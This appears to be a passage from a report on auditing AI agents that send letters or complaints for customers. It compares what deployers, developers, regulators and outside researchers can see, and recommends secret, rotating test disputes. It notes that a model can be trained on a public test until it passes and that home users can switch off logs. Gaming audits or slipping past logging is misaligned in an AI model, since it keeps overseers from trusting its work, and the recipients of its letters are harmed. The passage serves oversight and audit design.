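| Auditor | What it can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Letters, approvals, evidence and replies | It benefits from finding few errors |
| Developer | Training data, test results and sometimes the agent's activity | It may never see the letters, especially if the model is open-weight |
| Regulator | Recipients' complaints, and any logs that the law lets it demand | It usually gets involved after the harm |
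| Outside researcher | Public tests, its own test accounts and any logs that a deployer shares | The deployer can withdraw access |

The deployer is best placed to run routine audits, but an outsider should choose which letters to read so that the deployer cannot pick easy ones. An outside researcher can also test a product without the deployer's help by playing both the customer and the shop, which avoids sending a false complaint to a real business.

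The tests should also be independent. In May 2026, Anthropic handed its AI testing tool, Petri, to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said it did this so that people could see Petri's results as neutral. A developer can still train a model on a public test until the model passes, so auditors should keep some of their test disputes secret and replace them regularly.

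These checks don't cover people who run an open-source agent at home, because no company logs the agent's letters or samples them for review. The software's developers could include a log and the limits on sending, both on by default, but the user can switch them off, so the recipient may be the only person who checks the letters.
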